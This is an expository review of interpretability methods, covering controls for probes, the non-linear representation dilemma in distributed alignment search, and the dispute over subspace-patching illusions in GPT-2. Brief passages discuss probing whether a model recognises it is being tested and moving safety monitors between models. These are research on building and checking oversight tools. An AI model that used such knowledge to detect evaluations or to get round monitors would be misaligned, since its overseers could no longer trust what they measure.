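For labels that change over a sequence, *Refit the Probe* (2026) uses a control that moves each complete label sequence to a different input, keeping the labels in order. In a task that tracks whether a running count is odd or even, the control probes stayed at 50% accuracy, the best possible from position alone, while the real probes reached at least 99.97%.

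### Labels that follow from the wording

Shuffling also breaks any link between the labels and the text itself, so a probe that relies on wording will easily outperform one trained on shuffled labels. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) discusses this problem for contamination, where a model has seen benchmark questions during training. To test for contamination, researchers can train a probe to separate suspect questions from questions the model cannot have seen. But if the unseen questions are newer, they differ in topic and style, and earlier work had shown that a classifier can often separate such sets without using the model.

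Braun therefore adds a second control, the best classifier that uses only the surface text, and credits the model only with the probe's performance above that classifier's. This correction is itself uncertain, and allowing for its variation raised the p-value of Braun's only nominally significant result from 0.0075 to 0.0745.

The same problem arises without a trained probe. To measure whether a model recognises that someone is testing it, researchers often take the average activation on prompts that announce a test, subtract the average on ordinary prompts, and check how well this direction separates other prompts. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) examines a set of 400 prompts in which the "test" prompts are synthetic multiple-choice questions and the rest are real user requests, so the two groups differ visibly in form. A direction built to carry no information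 about testing still reproduced a substantial fraction of each published score. Researchers also usually report the score from the best layer and ignore which side of the direction each group falls on, which raises the score of even a random direction.

When a dataset includes translations, the same story can appear in the training data in one language and in the test data in another. In *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026) probed models for features of blame, such as intention, using stories in Chinese and English. They trained separate probes for each language to prevent this overlap. For stories built from templates, they also held out whole types of scenario, because stories of one type share a background.

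### Comparing the real rule with an equally hard one

Random labels can be easier or harder to learn than real ones, so the gap between a probe's accuracy on the two is difficult to interpret. Jin and Rinard (2024), in *Latent Causal Probing*, replace the random labels with labels from a different rule of the same difficulty. They trained a language model on programs that steer a robot around a grid, each shown with its starting and final grids. A probe then uses the model's activations to predict the robot's situation partway through the program. A powerful probe could read the program from those activations and work out the path by itself.

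For the comparison, they exchange the meanings of the movement commands, so that "turn right" might turn the robot left, and train a second probe to predict the path under the new rules. If the probe worked out the path by itself, both sets of rules should be equally easy to learn, because only the model's training favours the real ones.

Let A(T, P) be the accuracy when the model trains on data from rules T and the probe's labels come from rules P. Let R be the real rules and S the swapped ones. The contribution of the model's training is A(R, R) − A(S, R), but measuring it directly would require training another model under S. If A(R, S) ≥ A(S, R), which should hold when the two sets of rules are symmetric, then

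A(R, R) − A(S, R) ≥ A(R, R) − A(R, S).

Computing the right-hand side requires only a second probe. If the result is positive, some of the accuracy comes from what the model learned. This is a form of causal mediation analysis, which separates an effect into the parts due to different causal paths, here through the model and through the probe's own training.

The correction can reverse a comparison. With two hidden layers, the probe was right about 58% of the time for steps whose outcomes never appeared as final grids in the training data, and about 51% of the time for steps whose outcomes did appear. After the subtraction, the first group scored about 7 points and the second about 15.

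The method depends on knowing what the data would look like under other rules. That is easy for an invented programming language, but Jin and Rinard point out that it is much less clear what English would look like if "dog" were an adverb.

### One projection can match any pairs

Contrastive projections can memorise as well. Take n pairs of activations (xᵢ, yᵢ), each with d entries, and suppose that all 2n vectors are linearly independent. Stack the x's and then the y's as the rows of a matrix Z. Choose n different points c₁, …, cₙ, and let the matrix T list them twice, once for the x's and once for the y's. The exact solution for linear maps then applies, with Z as the sources and T as the targets:

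W = Zᵀ(ZZᵀ)⁻¹T satisfies ZW = T, so xᵢW = yᵢW = cᵢ for every i.

Both members of each pair land on the same point, and different pairs land on different points. For example, let

x₁ = (1, 0, 0, 0), x₂ = (0, 1, 0, 0), y₁ = (0, 0, 1, 0), y₂ = (0, 0, 0, 1).

The projection that sends (p, q, r, s) to (p + r, q + s) puts x₁ and y₁ at (1, 0), and x₂ and y₂ at (0, 1). Changing it to (p + s, q + r) matches x₁ with y₂ and x₂ with y₁ just as perfectly.

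The construction requires 2n ≤ d, so with 3,840 entries per activation it can cover up to 1,920 pairs. The 81 sums, each written in digits and in words, need only 162 independent vectors. If researchers train a separate projection for each kind of input, only the vectors within each set have to be independent, which doubles the limit to 3,840 pairs. Two output dimensions are enough, because the points can sit at different angles around a circle, where each vector has a cosine of 1 with its partner and less with every other vector.

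As with other linear maps, testing on new pairs exposes this kind of memorising.

### Length and topic survive held-out pairs

A projection can also succeed on new pairs by keeping some incidental property that partners share. For example, 1,000 new sentences and their translations might be spread evenly over 50 length classes, with each translation in the same class as its original. If the projection keeps only length, about 20 candidates look identical, and a random choice among them is right about 5% of the time, which is 50 times the chance rate. If it also keeps which of 20 equally common topics a sentence belongs to, and topic is unrelated to length, it finds the right partner about 63% of the time without keeping anything about what the sentence says on that topic.

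Refitting the projection on shuffled pairs wouldn't reveal this, because ordinary shuffling also breaks the match in length and topic. The true pairs would still score much higher than the shuffled ones.

Larger projections can capture more of what paired representations have in common. In *Time Series, Vision, and Language*, Yashwante and Yu (2026) combined pretrained models for numerical series, plots of those series and written captions. Before any fitting, activations for matching items were at about 90 degrees to each other, as expected for models with unrelated coordinates. They then trained projections into a common space without changing the models.

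On held-out data, replacing a simple two-layer projection with a larger one made matched items stand out more clearly from mismatched ones for every combination of data types, and it reduced the error after a Procrustes rotation. The underlying models stayed the same, so the improvement came entirely from the projection. However, the larger projection didn't change which data types aligned best. Series aligned better with plots than with captions under both projections. Comparing data types with the projection held constant is more informative than the score itself.

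Sometimes the training objective almost guarantees the reported result. In *GCAV*, He, Sinha and colleagues (2025) study directions that stand for concepts such as "striped" in image networks. A concept's measured importance often varies from layer to layer, so they train a contrastive projection to align the directions across layers, combine them into one, and penalise differences in the importance scores between layers. The scores then vary less. This may make explanations more stable, but it isn't independent evidence that the network represents the concept the same way in every layer.

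### Telling true partners from near misses

Shuffled partners are usually easy to reject because they differ from the true partner in almost every way. Deng (2026), in *Computation Over Geometry*, used a harder comparison, with sentence pairs that have nearly the same words. Some pairs have the same meaning and others have different meanings, like "the dog chased the cat" and "the cat chased the dog". Deng also matched the two groups for word overlap, so overlap alone scores between 0.47 and 0.55, where 0.5 is chance.

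When Llama 3, Mistral or Qwen2.5 processed the sentences separately, a linear probe given both activations could hardly tell which pairs had the same meaning, scoring 0.47 to 0.57. When the model read both sentences in one input, a probe on the last activation scored 0.90 to 0.96. Deng then replaced the second sentence with another from the same collection, which keeps the format and language but breaks the pairing. The score fell to between 0.46 and 0.54. The probe's success therefore depends on the two sentences belonging together, not merely on the presence of two sentences.

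Deng trained a small network on separately encoded sentences. With encodings from Qwen2.5-7B, it scored 0.98 to 0.99 at telling a sentence's true partner from a shuffled one. When trained on up to 20,000 pairs to tell paraphrases from non-paraphrases with the same overlap, it scored only 0.46 to 0.58. The usual contrastive objective sets the easier task because its mismatched pairs are random. A projection could therefore retrieve nearly every partner without separating a sentence from one that reverses its meaning. With 49,000 pairs, the score on the harder task rose to about 0.7 for most models and 0.87 for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen, so the encodings did contain some of the necessary information.

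Held-out pairs from the same collection can also be too easy a test. After Deng fine-tuned three sentence encoders on this data, they scored 0.87 to 0.93 on held-out pairs, but their scores on duplicate questions from another collection fell from 0.81–0.83 to 0.69–0.74.

### Random projections and new concepts

In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, Lee and Kondor (2026) tested whether a map between two models also works for concepts that were not used to build it. They began with simulated systems that share eight variables and each have up to 56 dimensions of unrelated variation. They trained five probes on one system, then tried to transfer a concept that those probes did not cover.

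A linear map between the full activations transferred the new concept with 99% accuracy when all the unrelated variation was present, while a random projection reached 57%. Without the unrelated variation, the random projection reached 90%, so a high score on such simple data is weak evidence for any particular fitted map.

Lee and Kondor see the full map's success as a problem for people who want to move safety monitors between models, because it doesn't indicate which concepts the original probes covered. But that success supports using the map as evidence of shared representations, because the two systems do have the eight variables in common and the map recovered one of them without using any labels.

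They also moved monitors from one Qwen model to others, using a map restricted to the directions the probes read. When the target was a randomly initialised network, four of the five monitors scored 0.51 to 0.58, but the harmful-content monitor scored 0.63. An untrained network's activations still contain some information about the text, so 0.5 is too low a baseline for that concept.

### Decoding and use

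The table lists what each control tests and what it can miss.

| Control | Explanation it tests | What could still produce the score |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | The probe memorises arbitrary labels | Wording, topic or position that goes with the real labels |
| Shuffled pairs | The map fits any pairing equally well | A property that true partners share, such as length |
| Surface-text baseline | The text predicts the answer without the network | Surface clues that the baseline misses |
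| Random projection | Almost any directions would do | A fitted direction that follows an incidental property |
| Held-out concepts | The map works only for the concepts used to build it | New concepts that correlate with the old ones |

None of these controls tests whether the network uses what the map finds. That requires changing the activation and observing the output. Some of the same controls can be used in such experiments. When Yu and colleagues push activations along a probe's direction, they compare the effect with that of equally large pushes along a random direction and along the direction of a probe trained on shuffled labels.

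Mehrafarin and Konstas's results suggest that a difference between activations can be consistent enough to decode across questions without giving a direction that improves the model's answers. Their probes could identify recovering activations on unseen questions. But when they averaged the directions from failed toward recovering activations over a whole task and turned the model's activation to the average, LLaMA's mean accuracy stayed at 46%. Directions built separately for each question raised it to 85%, though these came from activations already known to produce the right answer. The averaged direction isn't exactly what the probe uses, so this is not a direct test of the probe.

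## Unrestricted maps can fit any algorithm, even to untrained networks

DAS trains its map on the network's outputs after a swap, so a flexible enough map might supply a computation that the network lacks. The original method allows only rotations, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) allows any invertible map, meaning one that can be undone exactly. It proves that, under fairly mild assumptions, for every algorithm that solves the task, some such map gives perfect IIA.

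### The theorem

The theorem makes five assumptions about the network and the task:

1. The possible inputs form a list, finite or infinite, as texts and digital images do.
2. Different inputs have different activations at every layer.
3. At every layer, each possible answer has at least one activation from which the network clearly prefers that answer.
4. The network is large enough to give each of the algorithm's variables its own coordinate, in the right order, with at least one coordinate to spare in every layer.
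5. The network solves the task.

Each layer then has an invertible map under which every swap produces the output the algorithm predicts. As in DAS, the swapped values must come from runs on real inputs.

The second assumption matters most because no map can separate two inputs with identical activations. Sutter and colleagues proved that, ignoring rounding, transformers (the type of network behind current language models) satisfy this assumption with probability one when their weights are random. They also found no identical activations among 1,280,000 inputs to a small trained network in any of ten repetitions. The fifth assumption excludes untrained networks, so the evidence about them comes from experiments.

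The proof builds the map one layer at a time:

1. Give every activation that occurs a new set of coordinates, chosen so that each coordinate identifies the activation by itself. This is possible because there are far more real numbers than activations to label. Any single coordinate now determines all of the algorithm's variables.
2. Assign one coordinate to each variable. A swap combines the source's value for that coordinate with the base's values for the rest. If this combination never occurs in an ordinary run, the map can still send it back to any unused activation.
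3. Work out what the algorithm would output for this combination. The source's coordinate gives the swapped variable, and the spare coordinate gives everything else about the base.
4. Send the combination back to an unused activation from which the network gives that output. The third assumption guarantees one suitable activation, and small changes to it don't alter the answer, so there are enough for every combination to have its own.

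Ordinary runs stay the same because the map and its inverse cancel out. In swapped runs, the map works like a lookup table of the algorithm's answers.

Suppose a language model answers both "3 + 4" and "three plus four" correctly but processes digits and words completely separately. If the assumptions hold, some map gives the two formats a common coordinate for the sum, and swapping that coordinate between them always produces the right answer.

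### A four-input example

A network might take two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, and copy both into its activation. The next layer outputs 1 if the first entry exceeds 0.5 and 0 otherwise, so the network's output equals x₁ and doesn't depend on x₂.

A researcher proposes a different algorithm. It computes a variable v, which is 1 if the inputs differ and 0 if they match. It then outputs x₂ if v is 0 and the opposite of x₂ if v is 1, which also gives x₁ for all four inputs. The researcher then relabels the activations so that the first coordinate is v and the second is x₂.

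| Input and activation | Relabelled activation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| (0, 1) | (1, 1) | 0 |
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| (1, 1) | (0, 1) | 1 |

If the base input is (0, 0) and the source input is (0, 1), their relabelled activations are (0, 0) and (1, 1). Copying the first coordinate from the source into the base gives (1, 0). The table maps this back to the activation (1, 0), and the network outputs 1. The algorithm also predicts 1, since v is now 1 and x₂ is still 0. Without this intervention, the network doesn't output 1 on either input.

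All 16 combinations of base and source work this way, so the IIA is 100%, even though the network never compares its inputs. The map compares them when it relabels the activations, then undoes the comparison when it converts the activations back. A rotation cannot do this. The best swap along a single direction matches the algorithm in only 10 of the 16 cases.

### Experiments on trained and untrained networks

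The theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find such a map, so Sutter and colleagues tried three kinds. With the identity map, the neurons stay as they are and researchers only choose which to swap. The linear map is a rotation or reflection, as in DAS. The nonlinear map is a reversible network (RevNet), whose layers can be inverted exactly and whose size researchers can increase as much as they like.

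The first experiment used the task from the original DAS work, judging whether two pairs of objects show the same relation. The network had three layers of 16 neurons. For the hypothesis that it computes each pair's equality separately, the linear map's IIA fell substantially in the third layer, which suggests that the variables are easiest to find in earlier layers. With a ten-layer RevNet as the map, IIA was close to 100% in every layer, so it no longer indicated where the variables were. Even on a network with random weights, the most complex maps exceeded 80% IIA, well above chance.

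For one algorithm, which stores only the first object and does everything else in a single step, IIA stayed near 50% with every map. The RevNet didn't exceed 55% even on its own training set of 1,280,000 swaps, though it passed 99% on a training set of only 1,000. The perfect map is probably too complex for a RevNet of that size. Geiger, Harding and Icard see this difficulty as a sign of how contrived the theorem's maps can be.

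The second task used Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. A sentence introduces two people, one of whom then gives something to the other, and the model has to name the recipient. The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA. Only the two larger models learned the task. But with a RevNet, IIA was 100% at every size when the models' weights were random.

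The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer RevNet had nearly perfect IIA at every stage, including before training, while RevNets with one or two layers reached it only later. The linear map's IIA rose roughly in line with the model's accuracy but was sometimes higher.

### Why held-out accuracy is a weaker safeguard

These scores come from sentences that were not in the maps' training data. When a map is fitted between unrelated activations, testing it on new pairs exposes the spurious fit, because what the map learned does not apply to them. In this task, however, a real rule connects each sentence to its answer, and an untrained network's activations still preserve the sentence. A flexible map can learn to recognise the order of the names and to change the activation so that the network outputs the right name. This also works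 on new sentences of the same kind, so a high held-out score may only mean that the map has learned the task itself.

Sutter and colleagues also tried a harder split, with no names shared between the training and test sentences. On the untrained 410-million-parameter model, even the RevNet failed. On the trained model, the RevNet was still perfect and the linear map did reasonably well. The maps for the untrained model probably depended on particular names.

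### Untrained networks as a control

An untrained network is a useful control for learned interventions. Researchers keep the architecture, randomise the weights, and fit a new map in the same way. If the new map scores equally well, the original score is not evidence that training produced the algorithm.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns this comparison into a formal hypothesis test. Its title refers to a study in which standard methods found apparent responses to social situations in a dead salmon's brain scan. The same control also casts doubt on scores that don't involve swaps. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) scored how well automatically written explanations describe the features that sparse autoencoders find. The scores were similar for trained and random weights in Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion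 parameters.

However, subtracting the untrained score doesn't isolate the network's contribution, because the untrained score depends on the network as well as the map, much as a probe's score on random labels depends on the network as well as the probe. The two smallest Pythia models aligned less well after full training than before it, so the subtraction would give a negative number. Sutter and colleagues suggest that late in training, these models' activations concentrate in a few directions, which makes the necessary information harder to extract.

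*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* considers beating a random network a low bar and also suggests narrower comparisons, such as randomising a single block of layers or using a partly trained model. A partly trained model can show whether an alignment appears before the ability it is supposed to explain, as it did in the eight-layer RevNet.

### Restricting maps to linear ones

The simplest response is to allow only linear maps. This assumes that the network stores each variable in its own linear subspace, so that copying the coordinates of one subspace changes only the variable stored there.

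Sutter and colleagues' results give this some support. They trained networks on a task with three pairs of objects, where A, B and C record whether the objects in each pair are equal. The correct output is (A and B) or (B and C), which is logically the same as B and (A or C). One network learned to store the intermediate values of the first formula, and another learned to store those of the second. In the layer that held these values, linear maps gave a perfect IIA for the formula the network had learned. The other formula scored only about 75% in the first network and 65% in the second. With RevNets, both formulas scored almost perfectly in both networks.

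This is a favourable test for linear maps, because the training placed the variables on separate neurons. Networks not trained to do this may store variables differently. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe small recurrent networks, trained to repeat sequences, that store each symbol as a direction and its position as an order of magnitude. In a simple version with two symbols, the activation is a single number, to which A adds 1 in first position and 0.1 in second position, while B adds nothing. The sequences AA, AB, BA and BB are then stored as 1.1, 1, 0.1 and 0. Moving only the first symbol of BB into AA should give BA, or 0.1. But both positions share one coordinate, so copying that coordinate from BB gives 0, which is BB. A nonlinear map that separates the digits would give the correct 0.1.

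Some curved arrangements don't cause this problem. Language models seem to place the days of the week around a circle, but a circle lies in a two-dimensional linear subspace, and DAS can swap both dimensions together. Geiger, Harding and Icard know of no pretrained large language model that stores a causal variable nonlinearly, so linear maps are a reasonable starting point for language models. However, a variable may be present even if a linear search doesn't find it.

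A successful linear map isn't conclusive either, because linear maps can produce false matches, as Sutter and colleagues found in *Parasite Features*. They had earlier described the choice between maps that miss nonlinear variables and maps that can fit anything, which they called the non-linear representation dilemma.

### Reporting accuracy against complexity

Researchers could instead try maps of increasing size and report the accuracy of each. The Pythia results show why this helps, since simple maps succeeded only after training, while the largest succeeded throughout. But the field has no agreed way to weigh accuracy against complexity, and Sutter and colleagues point out that earlier researchers never resolved the same question for probes.

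Nonlinear encodings make the curve hard to interpret. A linear map would fail on the symbol code above and a more complex one would succeed, but the same pattern occurs in an untrained network. In the task with three pairs, the linear IIA for one formula rose in the last two layers during training and then fell, while the RevNet's stayed nearly perfect. Sutter and colleagues suggest that the network first stored the variables simply and later nonlinearly. The network may instead have stopped using them, with the RevNet's own computation keeping its IIA high. Testing an untrained network at each map size would provide a baseline, though RevNets often exceeded 80% on untrained networks too.

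### Requiring wider generalisation

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept that, with no limit on the maps, a network implements every algorithm in a minimal sense, because the map lets researchers control the output. But they put more weight on prediction, and deny that every such claim is a good explanation. Researchers usually want to know what a network will do in cases they haven't tested, and a map built from states unrelated to how the network works is unlikely to help. For example, if a model has an algorithm for checking whether a price lies between two limits, the algorithm should still work when the currency changes.

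The test with new names fits this view, and it doesn't penalise nonlinear encodings, since the RevNet passed on the trained model. It also separates a trained network from an untrained one more clearly than any other test in these experiments. But it covers only one task and one model size, and a map trained on enough names might learn a rule that works for any name. The trained model may also have passed because it represents all names similarly, which would help a map find their order even if the model never used the ABAB variable.

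### Limiting which interventions count

Another proposal is to count only some interventions as evidence, or "witnesses", for an algorithm. Geiger, Harding and Icard give the example of a circuit for the task with two pairs. One component, D₁, records whether the first pair matches, and another, D₂, computes the final answer directly from all four objects. No component compares only the second pair, but checking whether D₁ equals D₂ always shows whether that pair matches. After relabelling, the circuit therefore appears to compare each pair separately.

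To change the relabelled variable for the first pair, the researcher has to fix D₁ and also rewire D₂ so that it depends only on the second pair. Someone could reasonably refuse to count this as an intervention on a variable that the circuit already had. But it is hard to find a general rule for which maps to exclude. Geiger, Harding and Icard leave the class of permitted maps open and expect it to vary with the kind of system and the task.

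One possible rule counts a swap only if the resulting activation also occurs in an ordinary run. This excludes the theorem's general construction, which relies on unused activations, and accepts the correct nonlinear swap in the symbol code, which produces an activation of 0.1. But it also accepts the four-input example, where every swap produces one of the network's four ordinary activations.

### Several algorithms can pass on one network

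Limiting the maps might still leave more than one explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks small enough to search exhaustively. They trained one with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They tested two algorithms that compute XOR through different intermediate steps, matching those steps to groups of neurons without any rotation. They found 159 mappings with perfect IIA, including some for each algorithm.

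Méloux and colleagues found even more explanations when they started from the network instead of an algorithm. They identified 85 circuits, or parts of the network, that computed XOR perfectly alone, with an average of about 536 consistent interpretations per circuit. In the search that started from algorithms, the median number of perfect mappings rose from 8 to 3,700 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one.

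These networks have only two binary inputs, apart from some added noise, so only a few distinct swaps could tell one algorithm from another. A language model allows far more varied tests, but it also has vastly more places to put a variable, and nobody has shown that the added tests outweigh the added places. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, Méloux and colleagues still found 3,209 valid circuits in the final layers alone.

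Having several explanations may not matter to someone who only wants to predict or control the output. Méloux and colleagues compare the situation to classical mechanics, where two formulations describe the world differently but make the same predictions. It matters more for claims about shared representations, because these are claims that a variable is in the same place for two inputs. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement under matching interventions doesn't by itself establish where each variable is. If one mapping with perfect IIA puts the sum for digits and words on the same neurons and another puts it on different ones, we can't use IIA to choose between them.

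*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes two causes of this ambiguity. One is that many models fit the same data, and restricting the permitted explanations helps with this. The other is that a network has several pathways that are each sufficient for the behaviour, in which case researchers need more varied and better-targeted interventions. Méloux and colleagues also found fewer valid explanations when they trained networks to compute several logical functions at once, although the decline levelled off after four functions.

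## The dispute over subspace patching in GPT-2

Allowing only linear maps rules out the lookup tables behind the theorem on unrestricted maps, but even a patch along a single direction can change a network's output exactly as predicted without changing the variable that the network normally uses. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) explained how this happens in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, reported cases in GPT-2, and called the effect an interpretability illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include developers of DAS, rejected that label in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. The dispute matters for shared representations because, if a successful swap doesn't show that a network uses the swapped coordinate, then swapping a coordinate between "3 + 4" and "three plus four" doesn't show that the network uses the same one for both.

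### Joining an unread direction to a dormant one

A patch along a direction v changes the output only if the base and source activations differ along v and later layers respond to changes along v. In the illusion, these two properties come from two different directions.

Let u and w be perpendicular unit vectors. The direction u is causally disconnected, meaning that the inputs differ along it but changes along it don't affect later layers. The direction w is dormant, meaning that the inputs don't differ along it, although a change along it would alter the output. Patching along u alone therefore doesn't change the output, and neither does patching along w alone, because the patch copies in a value that the base already has.

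Now patch along their sum, v = (u + w)/√2. Write δ for the difference between source and base along u. There is no difference along w, so the difference along v is δ/√2, and the patch adds

(δ/√2)·v = (δ/2)·u + (δ/2)·w

to the base activation. Later layers ignore the first term but respond to the second. The patch has converted variation that the network doesn't use into movement along a direction that is normally still.

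If v makes an angle α with u, the patch moves the activation along w by δ·cos α·sin α, which is largest at 45 degrees, where v mixes u and w equally. DAS trains its direction to change the output, so training favors such mixtures wherever they exist.

### The three-neuron network

Makelov and colleagues illustrate this with a network that copies a number x to its output through three hidden neurons. The input weights are 1, 0 and 1, and the output weights are 0, 2 and 1:

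x → (x, 0, x) → 0·x + 2·0 + 1·x = x.

The first neuron varies with the input but has no influence on the output. The second would influence the output but is always zero. The third carries the number from the input to the output.

Take x = 1 as the base and x = 5 as the source, with hidden activations (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5).

| Patched direction | Hidden activation after the patch | Output |
|---|---|---|
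| First neuron, (1, 0, 0) | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second neuron, (0, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third neuron, (0, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Sum of the first two, (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The last two patches produce the same output as each other for every pair of inputs. Patching from x′ into x along (1, 1, 0)/√2 gives the activation ((x + x′)/2, (x′ − x)/2, x), and the output is 2·(x′ − x)/2 + x = x′. Both directions therefore have perfect IIA. The patches differ only in the hidden activations, where the last patch left the third neuron at 1 and activated the second neuron, which is zero in every unpatched run.

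### Name positions in GPT-2 Small

GPT-2 Small is a language model with 12 layers, numbered from 0. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position separately. Both add their results to a running total called the residual stream, which has 768 entries at each position. The MLP computes an activation with 3,072 entries, which a matrix W then maps back to 768. Changes to this activation along at least 2,304 dimensions therefore have no effect on the MLP's output. These dimensions form the null space of W, and the dimensions perpendicular to them, which do affect the output, form its row space.

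The task is indirect object identification. Given "Mary and John went to the store, and John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", the name that appears only once. Wang and colleagues had already traced how GPT-2 Small does this. At the last position, four attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write a signal indicating whether the repeated name came first or second in the opening clause. Name mover heads in later layers use this signal to attend to the other name and copy it. The layer-8 MLP is between the two groups, but Wang and colleagues found no significant contribution from it.

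Makelov and colleagues patched between prompts that differ only in the order of the first two names. The correct answer is "Mary" for both, but patching the position signal from "John and Mary" into "Mary and John" should make the name movers attend to the wrong position and the model answer "John". They used DAS to train one direction in the MLP's expanded activation and another in the residual stream after layer 8, both at the last position. The test prompts used names, objects, places and a sentence template that did not appear in training.

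Their main metric uses logits, the scores that a model gives to possible next tokens before the softmax. The logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John" is the logarithm of the odds between them. It averages about 3.3, which corresponds to odds of 27 to 1. The metric is the fractional decrease in this difference:

1 − (difference after the patch)/(difference before the patch).

A value of 0% means no change, and 100% means the patch removed the preference for "Mary". Above 100%, the model prefers "John", and a negative value means the patch strengthened the preference for "Mary", the correct answer. The table also gives the interchange accuracy, the share of patches that changed the model's answer to "John".

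| What the patch copies | Decrease in logit difference | Interchange accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Whole layer-8 MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Its read part alone | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Its unread part alone | 0% | 0.0% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned residual direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Its read part alone | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Its unread part alone | 13.9% | 0.4% |

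Makelov and colleagues proposed a test for the illusion that splits the learned direction v into an unread part, in the null space of W, and a read part, in its row space. They patched along each part alone, rescaled to length one. Because W erases the unread part, patching along v and patching along its read part change the MLP's output in the same direction, and the changes differ only in size. The drop from 46.7% to 13.5% therefore means that most of the change came from differences between the prompts that W doesn't read. The two parts have lengths of about 0.65 and 0.75, close to the equal mixture the theory predicts.

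Every direction in the residual stream can affect some later component, so Makelov and colleagues counted as "read" only the 192 dimensions that three name mover heads use to compute their attention. Removing the part of the learned direction outside those dimensions barely weakened the patch. They also computed, without DAS, the direction to which those heads' attention is most sensitive. Its cosine with the learned residual direction is 0.78, compared with about 0.03 between two random directions. Patching along it gave a decrease of 111.5%. Of the model's attention heads and MLPs, only the heads that Wang and colleagues had identified wrote different values along the learned residual direction for the two name orders.

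The MLP result doesn't depend on using a single direction. Patching a 100-dimensional subspace in the MLP gave a decrease of 62% and an accuracy of 13%. When Makelov and colleagues split each of the subspace's directions into read and unread parts and patched all the parts together, the decrease fell to 17% and the accuracy to 2%. The same operation in the residual stream left the results almost unchanged, at 200% and 86%.

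The effect also doesn't depend on what the MLP has learned. They sampled an MLP with random weights, scaled so that its outputs were as large as the real one's, and trained a direction in its activations. Adding the resulting change to the real MLP's output reduced the logit difference by more than the original direction had. The random MLP still received the position signal through the residual stream and could write to that stream, which was evidently enough to produce the effect.

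Makelov and colleagues expect similar directions in most MLPs that lie between two components communicating through the residual stream. W generally has full rank, so some hidden direction can write whatever the later component reads, and this provides the dormant direction. Their measurements also suggest that features in the residual stream remain linearly separable inside the MLP, even within the null space of W, which provides the disconnected direction. Both directions can exist whether or not the MLP takes part in the task.

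### From patched facts to edited weights

Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in factual recall, using the larger GPT-2 XL. They copied part of the model's activations from "The Colosseum is in" into its run on "The Eiffel Tower is in", to make it answer "Rome". For each pair of facts, they trained a separate direction in the MLP activation at the last token of the subject. These directions often changed the answer, but patching only their read parts, or the whole MLP activation, had almost no effect. The conference version of *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (2024) reports results for 40 pairs of facts. The difference between the two subjects' activations had a cosine similarity of about 0.9 with the unread part of the learned direction and about 0.4 with the read part.

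Such a patch has a permanent counterpart. Meng and colleagues had introduced a method called ROME, which changes a fact by adding a rank-one matrix abᵀ, the product of a column and a row, to the weights W of one MLP. To reproduce a patch along v from a source activation h_s into a base activation h_b, set

a = [v·(h_s − h_b)]·Wv,

and choose any b with b·h_b = 1. The edited matrix then gives

(W + abᵀ)h_b = Wh_b + a,

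which is exactly the patched output. Unlike the patch, the edit applies at every token, but in the experiments this made little difference to the model's answers.

This may explain why Hase and colleagues found that ROME can change a fact by editing layers where other methods detect no sign that the model stores it. If an MLP's activation identifies the subject and the MLP can write the new answer into the residual stream, an edit can link the subject to that answer even if the MLP does not store the fact.

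To test the reverse connection, Makelov and colleagues approximated ROME's edits with interventions along a single direction. In layers 20 to 35, the two methods had similar effects. When the researchers removed the unread part of each direction, the interventions achieved less than 0.001 of the possible increase in the new answer's probability. The approximation isn't an ordinary patch, because its vector can have any length and it takes no values from a source run.

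They don't consider a dormant pathway a flaw in an edit, because an edit is meant to change the model. But a successful edit doesn't show that the edited layer stored the fact.

### The faithful neuron and the decomposition test

Wu and colleagues turned the decomposition test on the three-neuron network. The output weights (0, 2, 1) define the only direction that the output reads. Relative to them, the third neuron splits into

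(0, 0, 1) = (0, −0.4, 0.8) + (0, 0.4, 0.2),

where the first part is unread and the second is read. With a base of 1 and a source of 5, patching the third neuron changes the output to 5. Using only the read part, as it stands, changes it to 1.8. The neuron that Makelov and colleagues treat as the faithful one has lost 80% of its effect, so their test would classify it as an illusion.

The 80% loss depends on leaving the read part at its reduced length. Makelov and colleagues rescaled it to length one in their experiments, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge. Rescaling eliminates the loss, although Wu and colleagues say it would make the loss even larger. The rescaled read part is (0, 2, 1)/√5. The two activations differ by 4/√5 along it, and the output changes by √5 for each unit of movement, so the patch produces the full increase of 4, from 1 to 5.

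Even with rescaling, the toy example doesn't show the test working, because neither version of the test picks out the third neuron as the faithful one. With rescaling, the misleading direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 also keeps 100% of its effect, because its read part lies along the same line as the third neuron's. Without rescaling, it keeps 40%, twice as much as the third neuron.

Wu and colleagues object more broadly that nothing keeps natural activations out of unread directions. In the toy network, every natural activation is a multiple of (1, 0, 1), and the output ignores the first entry, so a representation that follows this variation will contain an unread part. They agree that the effect will be common in MLPs, but they regard it as a fact about the geometry of representations, not an illusion.

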